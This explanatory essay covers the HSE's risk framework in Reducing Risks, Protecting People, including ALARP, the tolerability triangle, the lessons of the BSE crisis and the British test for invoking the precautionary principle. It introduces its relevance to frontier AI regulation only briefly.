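# Scientific uncertainty and precaution in the HSE's Reducing Risks, Protecting People, and their application to frontier AI

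## What the HSE document is and what the law behind it requires

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (R2P2, 2001) explains how the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator of work-related risks, decides how far people must control a hazard. It covers dangers as different as unguarded machinery and nuclear reactors, and includes a procedure for hazards whose likelihood or effects scientists cannot yet determine. Governments face a similar difficulty with frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) because they must choose safeguards with few accident records to guide them.

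### The 1974 Act

The legal basis for the HSE's work is the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. In the early 1970s a committee under Lord Robens reviewed how Britain regulated dangers at work. It concluded that more rules and more inspectors would never be enough, and that the main responsibility should lie with the people who create the risks and those who work with them. The Act therefore places broad duties on employers, the self-employed, designers, manufacturers and others to protect the public as well as workers, and gives them considerable freedom in how they do it.

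Many of these duties apply only "so far as is reasonably practicable", since nobody can guarantee absolute safety. The usual shorthand is that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. A firm must keep adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. This test goes back to a 1949 judgment, *Edwards v. The National Coal Board*.

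Under section 40 of the Act, the firm must prove that it could not reasonably have done more, which reverses the normal burden of proof. The court in *Pullen, R (on the application of) v Health & Safety Executive* noted that an earlier judgment had found this reversal compatible with the European Convention on Human Rights. Some regulations go further and impose absolute duties, with no defence of reasonable practicability.

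Two national bodies ran this system in 2001. The Health and Safety Commission proposed new laws and standards. The HSE advised the Commission, enforced the law alongside local authorities, and licensed nuclear power stations.

### From nuclear power stations to all work risks

R2P2 grew out of a dispute about nuclear power. In his 1986 report on the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that the HSE publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk from nuclear power stations. Many experts thought the figures were too uncertain and too hard for most people to grasp. The HSE went ahead with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), and revised it in 1992 after the inquiry into a proposed station at Hinkley Point had examined it closely. The HSE held that the people who bear a risk should have a say in whether it is tolerable.

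The HSE uses "tolerable" to describe a risk that people live with for the sake of a benefit, trusting that it is properly controlled but still wanting it reduced where possible. This differs from an acceptable risk, which people are content to take more or less as it stands.

Other industries adopted the approach, and in May 1999 the HSE issued a discussion document that extended it to every risk covered by the 1974 Act. It received more than 150 responses, most of them favourable. Meanwhile, public concern over BSE ("mad cow disease"), food and the railways had strengthened the demand for regulators to explain themselves. The HSE published the final text in 2001.

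R2P2 explains the HSE's own decisions, such as whether to propose a new law or what to put in guidance. The HSE publishes separate guidance for firms on what they should do. The consultation showed that some readers had mistaken the document's purpose, so the HSE amended the text to make it clearer. A firm assessing its risks looks at its own operations and usually asks what established good practice requires. The HSE may look at effects on society as a whole, and it often has to work out the good practice that firms will later follow. Many firms still wanted to copy the HSE's method, and the HSE welcomed this as long as they allowed for the difference in context.

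R2P2 remains in use. On its *Reducing risks, protecting people* web page, updated in July 2024, the HSE describes the material as the approach its inspectors use to evaluate risks and says it would not expect the average firm to look at it. *Evaluation of reducing risks, protecting people*, an HSE research summary, describes the document as the basis of all the HSE's regulatory activity. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), a separate regulator for the nuclear industry, has built its own framework on the idea of tolerable risk and states that this framework neither replaces nor contradicts R2P2.

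Pressure for change now comes from the nuclear industry, where the approach began. In November 2025, a government-commissioned review led by the economist John Fingleton recommended replacing the gross disproportion test with a broader test of proportionality. The barristers at 39 Essex Chambers (2026), in *The Nuclear Regulation Bill*, note that R2P2 would then need updating and that the effects could reach well beyond nuclear power. The government proposes a narrower change in *Building our nuclear nation* (2026). It leaves the tolerability framework unchanged, asks an expert panel to define the framework's terms for the nuclear sector, and promises a legal definition of "grossly disproportionate" for nuclear employers. Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that some of the promised clarifications, including those on risk definitions,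 were over 90 days late by the end of September.

### Hazard, risk and the Science Museum case

The HSE distinguishes between "hazard" and "risk", which mean much the same thing in ordinary speech. A hazard is the potential of something to cause harm because of what it is or how it tends to behave. A risk is the chance that the hazard will cause a stated kind of harm to someone or something that is valued. For example, the HSE treats the storage of a flammable liquid as the hazard, though one could argue that the true hazard is the liquid's chemistry. It does so because this directs attention to practical remedies: keeping less of the liquid, switching to a safer one, storing it better, or not storing it at all.

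Risk in this sense combines likelihood and consequence, but the HSE does not always weigh them equally. Where the consequences are particularly serious, or the likelihood is very uncertain, it may consider the consequences alone, in effect regulating the hazard. Some people challenged this practice, and the HSE suggests they may have done so because the 1974 Act refers to "risks" and never to "hazards".

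The HSE's reply came from a case about the Science Museum's cooling towers. An inspection found the bacteria that cause legionnaires' disease in two towers at one of the museum's buildings. In November 1989, an MP asked about prosecutions of museums that once had Crown immunity, and the Minister for the Arts confirmed that the Science Museum faced charges under the 1974 Act (Hansard, 1989). The charge fell under section 3(1), which requires an employer to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that its work does not expose people it does not employ to risks to their health or safety. Nobody had caught the disease, and the museum argued that the prosecution had not established any actual risk to the public.

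The Court of Appeal rejected that argument on 9 March 1993 and upheld the Crown Court's decision. The judges said that "risks" ordinarily meant the possibility of danger, and that the museum's reading required some verbal manipulation to bring in actual danger. They also relied on the Act's purpose of preventing harm. A narrower meaning would have made section 3 harder to enforce and led to the "substantial emasculation" of a central part of the Act, as the court put it in a passage quoted in XpertHR's *Risk involves no actual danger*. The museum also argued that the court should concentrate on whether anyone had been "exposed". This failed too, because exposure to a possibility of danger was sufficient.

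The HSE concluded from the judgment that a legal duty to deal with risks is also a duty to deal with hazards, because it calls anything that presents a possibility of danger a hazard. On this reading, the regulator can require controls before anyone has worked out how likely the harm is. The court was ruling on section 3, but the HSE reads "risk" the same way elsewhere in the Act. It adds that there is an overriding need for controls where a hazard may have irreversible and harmful consequences, "perhaps especially" when its nature and likelihood are very uncertain.

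That last step goes further than the case did. Legionnaires' disease was a known illness with a known cause, so the judges did not have to consider a danger whose existence was only conjectured. They also left the defence of reasonable practicability in place, so the wide meaning of "risks" determines whether the duty applies, but not how much an employer must do. The Act also does not cover every imaginable mishap. In *Regina v Porter* (2008), the Court of Appeal heard the appeal of a headmaster convicted under the Act after a three-year-old jumped from playground steps and later died. The judges noted that the playgrounds had many other places from which a child might jump and that none had caused any problem. The case suggests that everyday risks may fall outside the Act. The HSE expects firms to consider only hazards that are a reasonably foreseeable cause of harm. Whether they should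 plan for a foreseeable but unlikely event, such as an earthquake, depends on how bad the consequences would be.

### The six stages and the tolerability triangle

The HSE makes decisions in six stages. First, it asks whether the issue is one for it to decide; for example, it leaves Parliament to decide whether the benefits of nuclear power justify the risks. Second, it defines the issue and characterises the risk, which includes dealing with any scientific uncertainty. Third, it examines the options, which can range from doing nothing to a ban, along with their costs and any new risks they would create. Fourth, it adopts a decision, and fifth, it implements that decision through legislation, guidance or enforcement. Sixth, after a suitable interval, it checks whether the measures worked and whether new knowledge calls for different ones. In practice the stages overlap. The HSE often returns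 to an earlier stage because of what it has learned since, and it may skip some stages when it has to act quickly.

The fourth stage needs a standard for how much risk is too much. Regulators have generally used some mixture of a ceiling on the risk to any individual, a comparison of costs with benefits, and a requirement to use the best available technology. The HSE sees drawbacks in relying on any one of these. A ceiling can lead regulators to base decisions on unrealistic worst cases. Comparing costs with benefits sets no upper limit on risk. Always demanding the best technology would require furniture makers to install the equipment that keeps medicine factories clinically clean.

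The HSE's own framework, the tolerability of risk, combines all three. The HSE draws it as a triangle with three bands, where height represents the individual risk from an activity together with the societal concerns it raises. Societal concerns are concerns about hazards that could provoke a social and political response and damage trust in institutions. Risks in the top band are unacceptable whatever the benefits, and the HSE would rule out the activity unless a change could reduce the risk or there were exceptional reasons to keep the activity. Risks in the bottom band are broadly acceptable. They resemble those that people treat as trivial in daily life, and the HSE does not usually press for further action, although the duty to take reasonably practicable measures still applies. Risks in the middle band are tolerable. People put up with them in return for benefits such as jobs or electricity,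 expecting that someone has assessed the risk properly, keeps it as low as reasonably practicable and reviews it from time to time.

The HSE sets numerical boundaries for the risk of death. The upper limit for workers is 1 in 1,000 a year, which the HSE regards as just tolerable for any substantial group over a large part of a working life. The limit is 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them for the benefit of society as a whole. For both groups, the boundary between tolerable and broadly acceptable risk is 1 in a million a year. The risk of death from all causes, averaged over a lifetime, is about 1 in 100 a year, so a hazard at the lower boundary increases that risk by about one part in 10,000.

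These calculations usually concern a hypothetical person, such as the person most exposed to the hazard. An employer therefore cannot keep replacing workers and then claim that the job is low-risk because each of them does it only briefly.

The upper limits rarely decide a case. In 1999/2000 the annual death rate was about 1 in 21,000 in construction and 1 in 14,600 in mining and quarrying, both well below the limit for workers. Hazards that come near the limits also tend to raise societal concerns, which often matter more in the decision. (The HSE has a separate limit for single accidents with many deaths.) For most familiar hazards, the HSE starts from established good practice and expects firms to follow it whatever the estimated risk.

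A new hazard may have no established good practice, and the numerical limits are of little use if no one can estimate a probability to compare with them. The HSE then has to decide how cautious to be before it can place the hazard in the triangle.

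## How the BSE crisis shaped British policy on uncertain risks

In the late 1980s, British ministers had to decide how to respond to a new cattle disease without knowing whether people could catch it. The disease, bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), destroys the brain and kills every animal that develops symptoms. For years the government took precautions against BSE while assuring the public that beef was safe. In March 1996 it announced that the disease had probably spread to humans. The HSE drew up Reducing Risks, Protecting People (R2P2) in the aftermath.

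### The feed ban of 1988

Pathologists at the government's Central Veterinary Laboratory recognised BSE as a new disease in November 1986. Affected cows had sponge-like holes in their brains, as do sheep with scrapie, a disease British farmers had known for more than 200 years. Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD), a rare and fatal disease in humans, belongs to the same family.

By the end of 1987 the laboratory's epidemiologist, John Wilesmith, had traced BSE to meat and bone meal, a protein supplement made from the remains of slaughtered animals. The leading explanation was that scrapie had passed from sheep to cattle through this feed. There was good evidence that the feed was the source, but the link to scrapie was an assumption, and a comforting one, because people had eaten sheep for generations without any sign of catching scrapie.

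The government banned feeding ruminant remains to cattle and sheep from 18 July 1988. In August it began to slaughter and destroy cattle with symptoms of BSE. It took both measures before anyone had shown that the disease could harm humans.

The feed ban did not keep the banned protein out of cattle feed entirely, because pig and poultry feed could still contain it and many mills made both kinds of feed on the same equipment. Officials assumed that the traces were too small to matter. A later experiment showed that one gram of infected brain was enough to give a cow BSE. Tens of thousands of cattle born after the ban developed the disease. The ban still cut new infections sharply. But BSE takes about five years to produce symptoms, so the number of sick cattle kept rising until 1992, and for several years officials could not tell from the case figures how well the ban was working.

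### The Southwood report and its caveat

In the spring of 1988 the chief medical officer, Sir Donald Acheson, advised ministers to consult experts on the danger BSE posed to people. They appointed a small working party under Sir Richard Southwood, an Oxford zoologist. It set out its findings in the *Report of the Working Party on Bovine Spongiform Encephalopathy* (1989), dated 3 February.

The working party thought the risk to humans was remote. According to the government's summary for the House of Lords, recorded in Hansard, the main reason was that scrapie had been in Britain for over 200 years with no evidence that it had spread to people. The working party expected cattle to be a "dead-end host", from which the disease would not spread further, and considered it "most unlikely" that BSE would have any implications for human health. It added that if this assessment was wrong, the implications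 would be "extremely serious".

The argument from scrapie was reasonable but fragile, because it assumed that BSE was scrapie in a new host and that the agent would behave in cattle as it had in sheep. Scientists already knew that passing an agent of this kind through a new species could change which other animals it could infect. The caveat allowed for this possibility, but the report gave readers little idea of how much confidence to place in the assessment or what evidence would overturn it.

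The recommendations were also uneven. Cattle with symptoms were already being destroyed, but infected animals that still looked healthy continued to enter the food supply. The working party's only advice about these animals was that manufacturers should keep certain organs out of baby food. It did not explain why adults could safely eat the same organs.

Ministers soon stopped mentioning the Southwood report's warning about what would follow if the experts were wrong. On 16 February 1989, after the government had received the report but before publication, the agriculture ministry told MPs that there was no evidence of transmission to humans, according to Hansard. On 4 April the MP Ron Davies asked about the hazard from cattle incubating BSE without symptoms. Hansard records that the junior minister Donald Thompson replied in one sentence that the report had found implications for human health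 "most unlikely". He left out the warning, although Davies had asked about the animals on which the report was weakest.

### The offal ban and its enforcement

The government went further than its advisers. On 13 June 1989 the agriculture minister, John MacGregor, announced a ban on using the cattle organs most likely to carry infection, such as the brain and spinal cord, in human food. It took effect in England and Wales that November. The ban was the main protection against eating infected meat from cattle without symptoms, and the government introduced it without requiring proof that such cattle were dangerous to eat.

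MacGregor's explanation made the ban sound less important than it was. In his written answer in Hansard, he noted that the working party had regarded the risk to humans as remote, and he presented the next step as "a matter of extreme prudence". Slaughterhouse workers and meat inspectors could easily conclude that the ban was a gesture to calm the public and an occasional lapse would do no harm.

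Local authorities enforced the ban until April 1995, when a national Meat Hygiene Service took over. Inspections that year found pieces of spinal cord still attached to carcasses that inspectors had passed as fit to eat. In December 1995 the government stopped manufacturers from using machines to recover scraps of meat from cattle backbones, a process that could pick up spinal cord. It had also banned the same organs from all animal feed in September 1990, after a pig developed the disease in a laboratory experiment, but that rule was hard to enforce and firms often broke it.

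Southwood wrote in *'Too secret...too late'* that one might never know whether lax enforcement after 1989 had caused even a single human death. But he was sure that the epidemic would not have happened if ruminants had not been fed animal remains.

### Reassurance up to March 1996

In May 1990 a domestic cat died of a spongiform disease. Scrapie had never been known to affect cats, so the case weakened the argument that BSE would behave like scrapie. The new agriculture minister, John Gummer, responded to the public alarm by offering his young daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras, and Acheson said British beef was safe to eat.

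The government also prepared for the possibility that it was wrong. In 1990 it set up both a standing committee of scientists, the Spongiform Encephalopathy Advisory Committee (SEAC), and a unit in Edinburgh to watch for changes in the pattern of CJD. But the unit could detect harm to people only after it had happened, and research that might have given an earlier warning was slow to start.

The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* (2001) gives several examples of the delay. The agriculture ministry's early position relied on the belief that cows did not pass BSE to their calves, but researchers began to test this only in 1989 and eventually found that transmission did occur. Experiments on whether cattle could catch scrapie from sheep, the favoured explanation for the epidemic, did not begin until 1996. Nobody ever surveyed how many infected cattle without symptoms were entering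 the food chain. Throughout this period the government cited a lack of evidence while making little effort to look for it. The agency calls this a classic case of mistaking "no evidence of harm" for "evidence of no harm".

By March 1996 the Edinburgh unit had found ten cases of CJD in unusually young people, with a pattern of brain damage it had not seen before. On 20 March the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told Parliament that SEAC thought the most likely explanation was exposure to BSE before the 1989 offal ban. The evidence was still circumstantial, but later laboratory work strengthened it. The new disease, variant CJD, has killed 178 people in Britain, far fewer than some forecasts at the time allowed for.

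### What the Phillips Inquiry found

The Labour government elected in 1997 asked a senior judge, Lord Phillips, to examine how officials had responded to BSE up to 20 March 1996. The inquiry had to judge them by what they could have known at the time. It published its sixteen-volume report in October 2000.

The Phillips inquiry's verdict was milder than many people expected. It found that the government had not lied, because ministers and officials had believed what they said about the risk. It judged that most of the people involved deserved credit and that the main measures were sensible, although some came late and many were badly enforced. Times Higher Education's *Following that Whitehall herd instinct* reported that Phillips praised the veterinary pathologists for spotting the disease early in the epidemic. He also thought the Edinburgh unit's prompt detection of variant CJD vindicated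 the decision to create it.

The inquiry was more critical of the way people had handled uncertainty. Officials and ministers had treated the Southwood report as if it had settled the question of human risk, when it offered a provisional opinion based on very little evidence. This belief affected how carefully people carried out the precautions. The inquiry also held that the working party had misapplied the ALARP principle, which the HSE also uses. Even a remote risk called for reasonably practicable precautions, and one of these was keeping the most dangerous organs of apparently healthy cattle out of food. On this reasoning, ordinary British safety practice required the offal ban, and it was wrong to describe the ban as "extreme prudence".

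The inquiry traced the reassurance to a fear of public overreaction. A passage from its first volume, quoted by emfs.info, a website about electromagnetic fields, describes officials' worry that each new finding "would cause disproportionate alarm". They feared that the press and dissident scientists would seize on it, and that a scare about food, or even vaccines, would follow. A vaccine scare was a serious danger, since unvaccinated children could die of diseases whose risks were already known. But reassurance worked only as long as the experts were right. When they turned out to be wrong, people felt betrayed, and the government had no contingency plan for the announcement it had to make.

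Secrecy had caused trouble from the start. In the first half of 1987 the agriculture ministry restricted what its staff could tell outside vets and scientists about BSE, and it did not consult the health department about the danger to people until March 1988. The inquiry thought both decisions had caused delay. Southwood was harsher, and thought the ministry was too secretive, too "soft" on industry and too keen to keep research in-house. He also accused it of interpreting scientific advice too optimistically.

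Ministers were partly at fault for how they used that advice. They often asked Southwood's group, and later SEAC, what the government should do, though the committees' expertise was in the science. A committee that expects ministers to adopt its recommendations may start to weigh cost and public reaction, and outsiders then cannot tell which parts of its advice are scientific. The inquiry wanted committees to explain their reasoning and state how uncertain they were, and departments to keep enough expertise to question the answers.

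Some readers thought this was too lenient on the scientists. Times Higher Education noted a widespread view that civil servants had fared much worse in the report. The complaint has some merit, because the working party chose the phrase "most unlikely" and left the gap in protection that MacGregor later filled. But it also wrote the caveat, and it could not control how ministers quoted its own report.

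### The response to the inquiry

The BSE inquiry recommended that the government take reasonable precautions even where a risk to humans seems unlikely, and that it be open about the risk, according to a summary by the Health Foundation, a British health charity. The inquiry also called for better contingency planning and clearer responsibility for coordinating research into new diseases.

The government published an interim reply in February 2001 and a full one that September. It accepted the broad lessons about openness and uncertainty, and some reforms were already under way. In March 1997, a year after Dorrell's announcement, the chief scientific adviser, Robert May, had issued guidelines on the use of scientific advice, in which he told departments to look for problems early, consult a wide range of experts and be candid about uncertainty. The government revised the guidelines in July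 2000 and added a code of practice for scientific advisory committees in December 2001. It had also moved responsibility for food safety to a new Food Standards Agency in April 2000, so that the ministry that promoted farming was no longer mainly responsible for protecting consumers.

The reply to Phillips also mentioned work on a common policy for applying the precautionary principle, the rule that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay action against serious harm. The Interdepartmental Liaison Group on Risk Assessment (ILGRA), a committee that tried to make departments assess risks consistently, was responsible for this work. Its secretariat used an HSE address, so the regulator writing R2P2 was close to the discussion. ILGRA's *The Precautionary Principle* (2002) explains that departments agreed on the need for precaution but disagreed considerably about what the principle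 meant and how to apply it.

### How much of the policy came from BSE

This work began before the Phillips report was published in October 2000, so the report cannot have prompted it. Ministers endorsed ILGRA's remit to "develop a consistent policy on a precautionary approach" in December 1998, and the HSE issued its discussion draft of R2P2 in May 1999. Phillips's findings may have influenced the final versions of both documents, which appeared in 2001 and 2002, but the HSE was also revising its draft in response to the consultation.

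The crisis of 1996 is a more plausible cause. It came before both projects, and the HSE acknowledged the public concern over BSE in the preface to R2P2. ILGRA also cites BSE and genetic modification as examples of problems that even the best available science could not definitively answer. Its guidance warns officials never to mistake an absence of evidence of risk for evidence of no risk, the mistake that the European Environment Agency found in the government's handling of BSE.

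Even so, much of the policy had other origins. The HSE's tolerability framework and the reasonable practicability test predated the crisis. The precautionary principle came into British policy through environmental protection. A 1990 white paper on the environment endorsed precautionary action, and in 1992 Britain signed the Rio Declaration, which contains the best-known version of the principle. A white paper on sustainable development publicly committed the government to a more consistent approach in May 1999. By then, disputes over genetically modified crops were adding to the pressure.

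The BSE crisis explains the timing of the British policy and its emphasis on openness better than it explains the method, because the HSE already had a way of deciding how far to reduce a risk it could estimate. After 1996 it was much harder for any department to argue that it could safely wait for better evidence before acting on a risk too uncertain to estimate.

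## When the HSE invokes the precautionary principle

In R2P2, the HSE invokes the precautionary principle only when there is good reason to expect serious harm and the science is too uncertain for a normal risk assessment.

### Ignorance and uncertainty

The HSE distinguishes uncertainty from ignorance, which it defines as a lack of awareness of factors that bear on the issue. Because of ignorance, a risk assessment may miss hazards that nobody has thought of. Under uncertainty, people have identified the relevant factors but cannot precisely describe the harmful effects or their likelihood. Nobody could allow for BSE before pathologists recognised the disease, which was a case of ignorance. Uncertainty followed, because for years nobody knew whether people could catch it.

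To reduce ignorance, the HSE consults people from many disciplines and interest groups, and tries to share its thinking early enough for outsiders to point out what it has missed. In 2001 its systems for gathering information on risk took up about a quarter of its resources, and inspectors learned more during routine visits. In its 2002 guidance, ILGRA uses "ignorance" a little differently, reserving the word in its diagram for the extreme case in which both the likelihood and the consequences of a hazard are highly uncertain.

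The HSE divides uncertainty into three kinds. One is knowledge uncertainty, which comes from poor data, such as sparse accident statistics or random errors in experiments. Statisticians can express it with confidence limits, which give a range around an estimate. Assessors can also use sensitivity analysis, varying their assumptions to see how much the result changes, to find where more research would help most. Some of that research may be technically impossible or too expensive.

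Modelling uncertainty is doubt about whether the assessors have represented the dangerous process correctly. The HSE gives the example of a crack growing in the wall of a pressure vessel, a container for pressurised gas or liquid. Engineers model how the crack's growth depends on factors such as the material's properties and the stresses the vessel has undergone in service. The model predicts when and how the vessel will fail, which helps them specify the material, monitor the vessel and plan how to limit the damage. But they can model each factor in many ways, and every choice is open to question. If they choose badly, their confidence limits may be narrow and still exclude the true date of failure.

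The main safeguards against a bad model are rigorous peer review and openness to rival hypotheses. In the hardest cases, nobody can test the rival hypotheses properly, and the HSE has to rely on expert judgement. Confidence in the result then depends on how the HSE chose the experts and dealt with any real or apparent bias.

The remaining kind of uncertainty is limited predictability. Some systems are so sensitive to their starting conditions that two that appear to start in the same state can end in different ones. Any error in measuring those conditions limits how far ahead anyone can forecast. The HSE suggests no remedy.

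### The two-part test

None of these kinds of uncertainty is enough to trigger the precautionary principle. For example, engineers may disagree about how a crack in a vessel grows and still know enough to decide how often to inspect the vessel.

The HSE cites the Rio Declaration's version of the principle. This rules out one excuse for postponing cost-effective measures, but it leaves open how plausible a threat has to be before precaution is warranted, a question raised in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*. The HSE's policy is more specific. It invokes the principle where both of these conditions hold:

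- There is good reason to believe that serious harm might occur, even if the likelihood is remote. The reason may come from empirical evidence or from a plausible causal hypothesis.
- The information gathered so far about consequences and likelihood is so uncertain that nobody can evaluate the possible outcomes with enough confidence to continue the risk assessment.

The first condition excludes pure speculation. It also excludes cases of ignorance, because nobody can have a good reason to expect harm from something that nobody has noticed. Officials still cannot dismiss a threat merely because it is improbable. The Southwood working party thought the risk of BSE to humans was remote, but under this test that opinion alone would not have ruled out applying the principle.

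The second condition may not be met even when the risk has no numerical estimate. In 1993 the HSE studied crowd safety at Pinner Fair, which draws about 50,000 people to the narrow streets of a London suburb. It observed how operators set up, ran and dismantled the fair, compared their arrangements with good practice at similar events, and ranked the risks on a five-point scale from "very low" to "very high". The organisers and emergency services agreed on improvements, and a follow-up study in 1994 found that crowd safety was significantly better. The HSE could assess the risks without knowing the probability of a crush, so it did not need the precautionary principle.

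ILGRA adopted almost the same test for the whole of government, and extended it to animals, plants and the environment. It says "harmful effects" where the HSE says "serious harm", and suggests judging them by factors such as severity, irreversibility, the numbers affected and knock-on effects. It also tells officials to use the best scientific advice available in the time they have to decide. A question that scientists could answer in ten years may therefore count as too uncertain if a department must act this year.

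Once a hazard meets both conditions, the HSE still carries out a form of risk assessment, using scenarios in place of the missing probabilities.

### What counts as good reason

ILGRA describes three ways of showing good reason to expect harm. Officials can point to empirical evidence or draw an analogy with another activity, product or situation that has proved dangerous. They can also give a sound theoretical explanation of how the harm might arise, with peer review "as necessary". Reviewers would check whether the explanation is sound, which is a lower standard than showing that the harm will probably happen.

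Analogies can support opposite conclusions, as they did with BSE. The comparison with scrapie suggested that people were safe, whereas Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease showed that a disease of the same family could kill them. Officials applying the later test would have needed only a good reason to think that harm might occur. They had one despite the example of scrapie, so they would not have had to decide which comparison was better.

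Like ILGRA, the HSE does not take an absence of evidence of risk as evidence that there is no risk. But it adds that if people have made appropriate and thorough efforts to find a risk and persistently failed, this "may be indicative". ILGRA is slightly firmer and says that officials should take such a failure into account. Without this qualification, precaution would apply to a hazard indefinitely, however much research failed to find a risk.

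A negative result is stronger evidence of safety when the research was more likely to detect the harm. Suppose an official believes there is a 10% chance that a substance is dangerous, and a study that never gives false alarms finds nothing. If the study had only a 20% chance of detecting a real danger, the official's estimate should fall to about 8%. If it had a 95% chance, the estimate should fall to about 0.6%. BSE develops so slowly that seeing no illness in exposed cattle after two years would have been weak evidence of safety.

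### The principle and ordinary caution

ILGRA treats the precautionary principle as narrower than regulators' general caution, which often extends to dangers that scientists understand well. Its example is a large chemical plant that handles well-known flammable or toxic products. Regulators treat such a plant cautiously because it imposes a risk on its neighbours, an accident could be serious, and people particularly dread such accidents. The usual methods of estimating the risk around the plant also tend to overstate it. But the principle does not apply, because the science is good enough to assess the risk. BSE and genetic modification did call for the principle, because the science could not settle what the risks were.

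Other reasons for caution have little to do with scientific uncertainty. ILGRA mentions hazards that affect children, and hazards such as air pollution that individuals cannot avoid by making an informed choice. Society may also decide that the benefits of a hazard are not worth having, as it did with most uses of asbestos. Engineers make bridges stronger than their calculations require, and toxicologists allow a margin for error when they assess chemicals. The HSE describes such margins as "inherently precautionary", which makes them easy to confuse with the precautionary principle, while ILGRA calls them "cautionary".

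Ordinary caution can lead to worse decisions. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) usually expects operators to use pessimistic data and assumptions when they are uncertain, but its *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) warns against overdoing this in the analysis of severe accidents. An operator whose assumptions are too pessimistic may wrongly conclude that no further safety measure is reasonably practicable. Realistic estimates can lead to safer outcomes, but they can also miss "cliff-edge effects", in which a small change in the assumptions greatly increases the radiological consequences, so ONR wants operators to test for these as well.

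The economists Gollier and Treich, cited by the OECD, draw a similar distinction between prevention, which manages risk, and precaution, which manages the wait for better scientific information. In prevention, a regulator can decide how far to keep houses from a chemical plant without waiting for new science. When a department invokes the precautionary principle, ILGRA expects research to follow, because the department has acted before the main scientific question is answered.

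The HSE's usual example of a highly uncertain hazard is the release of genetically modified organisms. It notes that the consequences may be irreversible and that only international action will have any effect. It also cites such releases as a case where severity matters more than likelihood. The HSE holds that having safety measures available does not automatically justify going ahead with an activity, particularly when estimates of the risk are very uncertain.

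Later disputes over genetically modified crops raised the question of whether the principle should apply to the whole technology or to particular products. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee concluded that genetic modification did not in itself require the principle. GMWatch, a website that campaigns against the technology, quoted this conclusion alongside a critic's reply that the evidence did not clearly show these crops to be as safe as others. The committee's view fits the British test better, because "good reason" has to concern some harm that a crop might cause, and the method of producing the crop may not provide such a reason. The critic could still satisfy the test by identifying a plausible way the method itself creates a danger.

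### The Regulatory Policy Committee's four stages

The Regulatory Policy Committee, an independent body that examines the evidence behind proposed regulations, turned ILGRA's test into a checklist in January 2020. Its *RPC guidance note on ‘using the precautionary principle’* leaves the decision to invoke the principle to government departments. At the final stage of scrutiny, the committee can criticise a department's use of the principle but cannot give the proposal a failing grade for it.

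The first stage concerns evidence of harm. ILGRA had listed empirical evidence, analogy and theory as alternatives, whereas the Regulatory Policy Committee ranks them. The Committee prefers direct evidence, such as records of past harm. Without it, a department can use evidence from a comparable activity or product. If neither exists, as may happen in a highly novel field, the department can rely on a strong theoretical argument. Ideally it would have all three.

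At the second stage, the department considers whether the harm that doing nothing could cause is bad enough to justify acting. The decision may be straightforward if many people could die. The Regulatory Policy Committee accepts that less clear cases will depend partly on how much risk politicians are willing to tolerate. A department that calls a harm irreversible must provide evidence, for example that returning to the previous situation would be impossible or very expensive, or that later measures would be much less effective. The department should also consider how its proposal would affect innovation, investment and competition.

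The third stage is to test whether the science is too uncertain to assess the risk, and the fourth is to plan for review. The Regulatory Policy Committee suggests that a precautionary measure may need a review sooner than the five years common for regulations, and that the review should re-examine the original decision to invoke the principle. Departments often miss even the normal deadline. In *Departments are still failing to meet their legal obligations to review regulations*, the committee's chair, Stephen Gibson (2026), reported 40 overdue reviews of regulations of all kinds in November, down from 47 in May.

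### Whether a plausible hypothesis is enough

Critics of the precautionary principle often argue that it is too easy to invoke. People can easily imagine how a new technology might cause a disaster, and the less scientists know about the technology, the harder the story is to refute. That lack of knowledge also helps to satisfy the second condition of the British test, so the case for precaution could look strongest when there is the least evidence. If plausibility were all that mattered, the principle would support both sides, because an opponent could also imagine a disaster caused by the precaution itself, such as an epidemic that a delayed vaccine would have prevented.

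The Regulatory Policy Committee warns that anyone who reads the two conditions without the rest of ILGRA's guidance could use them to justify almost any intervention for which the evidence is poor. In the committee's view, a department with weak evidence must also show that the risk is unlikely to become clear enough to assess before it is too late to intervene effectively, and it should first make every effort to reduce the uncertainty. This prevents a department from neglecting research and then citing the lack of evidence as its reason to act.

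BSE would probably have met this stricter standard in 1989. If the government had waited for proof that people could catch the disease, many more would have eaten infected meat. The government was slow to start experiments, but it had good grounds to ban the most dangerous organs before the results arrived.

The committee's answer deals better with missing research than with far-fetched hypotheses. Theory comes last in its ranking, but in a new field a department can still rely on theory alone, and the committee does not say how convincing it must be. One could ignore any catastrophe below a certain probability. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* examines the problems that arise when defenders of the principle add such a threshold. For example, several hazards may each fall just below the threshold but together exceed it. A threshold would also be hard to use in the British test,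 which applies when nobody can estimate the probability with confidence. Officials have to judge the quality of the argument instead, and ILGRA admits that its criteria are "inevitably judgmental".

Demanding too much research before acting is also dangerous. ILGRA wanted the principle to prevent "paralysis by analysis", in which officials keep postponing a decision because they want more information. A department told to make "every effort" to reduce uncertainty could easily do this. The committee's condition that action must come before it is too late limits the delay, though a department may know too little about a hazard to tell when that will be.

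The low threshold for invoking the precautionary principle is easier to defend because invoking it does not commit the government to drastic action. ILGRA requires a proportionate response, which might be no more than research or public information, and treats a ban as a last resort. Andy Stirling, a co-director of the STEPS Centre, which gave evidence to the parliamentary inquiry into genetically modified crops, also argued that precaution "does not necessarily mean a ban". A sound theory that a product is harmful may justify paying for experiments even without direct evidence, but banning the product would need a much stronger case.

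## How worst-case scenarios stand in for missing probabilities

When scientists cannot say how likely a hazard is to cause harm, or how bad the harm would be, the HSE continues the risk assessment by making assumptions. A set of assumptions about how the hazard could cause harm makes up a "credible scenario". The HSE can then compare possible controls in much the usual way, although the result depends heavily on the scenario it chose.

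### The diagram in R2P2

An appendix to R2P2 contains a diagram of the method. One axis shows uncertainty about the likelihood of an event, and the other shows uncertainty about its consequences. Each corner calls for a different approach:

| | Consequences well understood | Consequences very uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood well understood | Carry out an ordinary risk assessment | Assign "putative" (supposed) consequences to the hazard |
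| Likelihood very uncertain | Assume the event will happen and look only at its consequences | Ignorance, for which the diagram offers no assumption |
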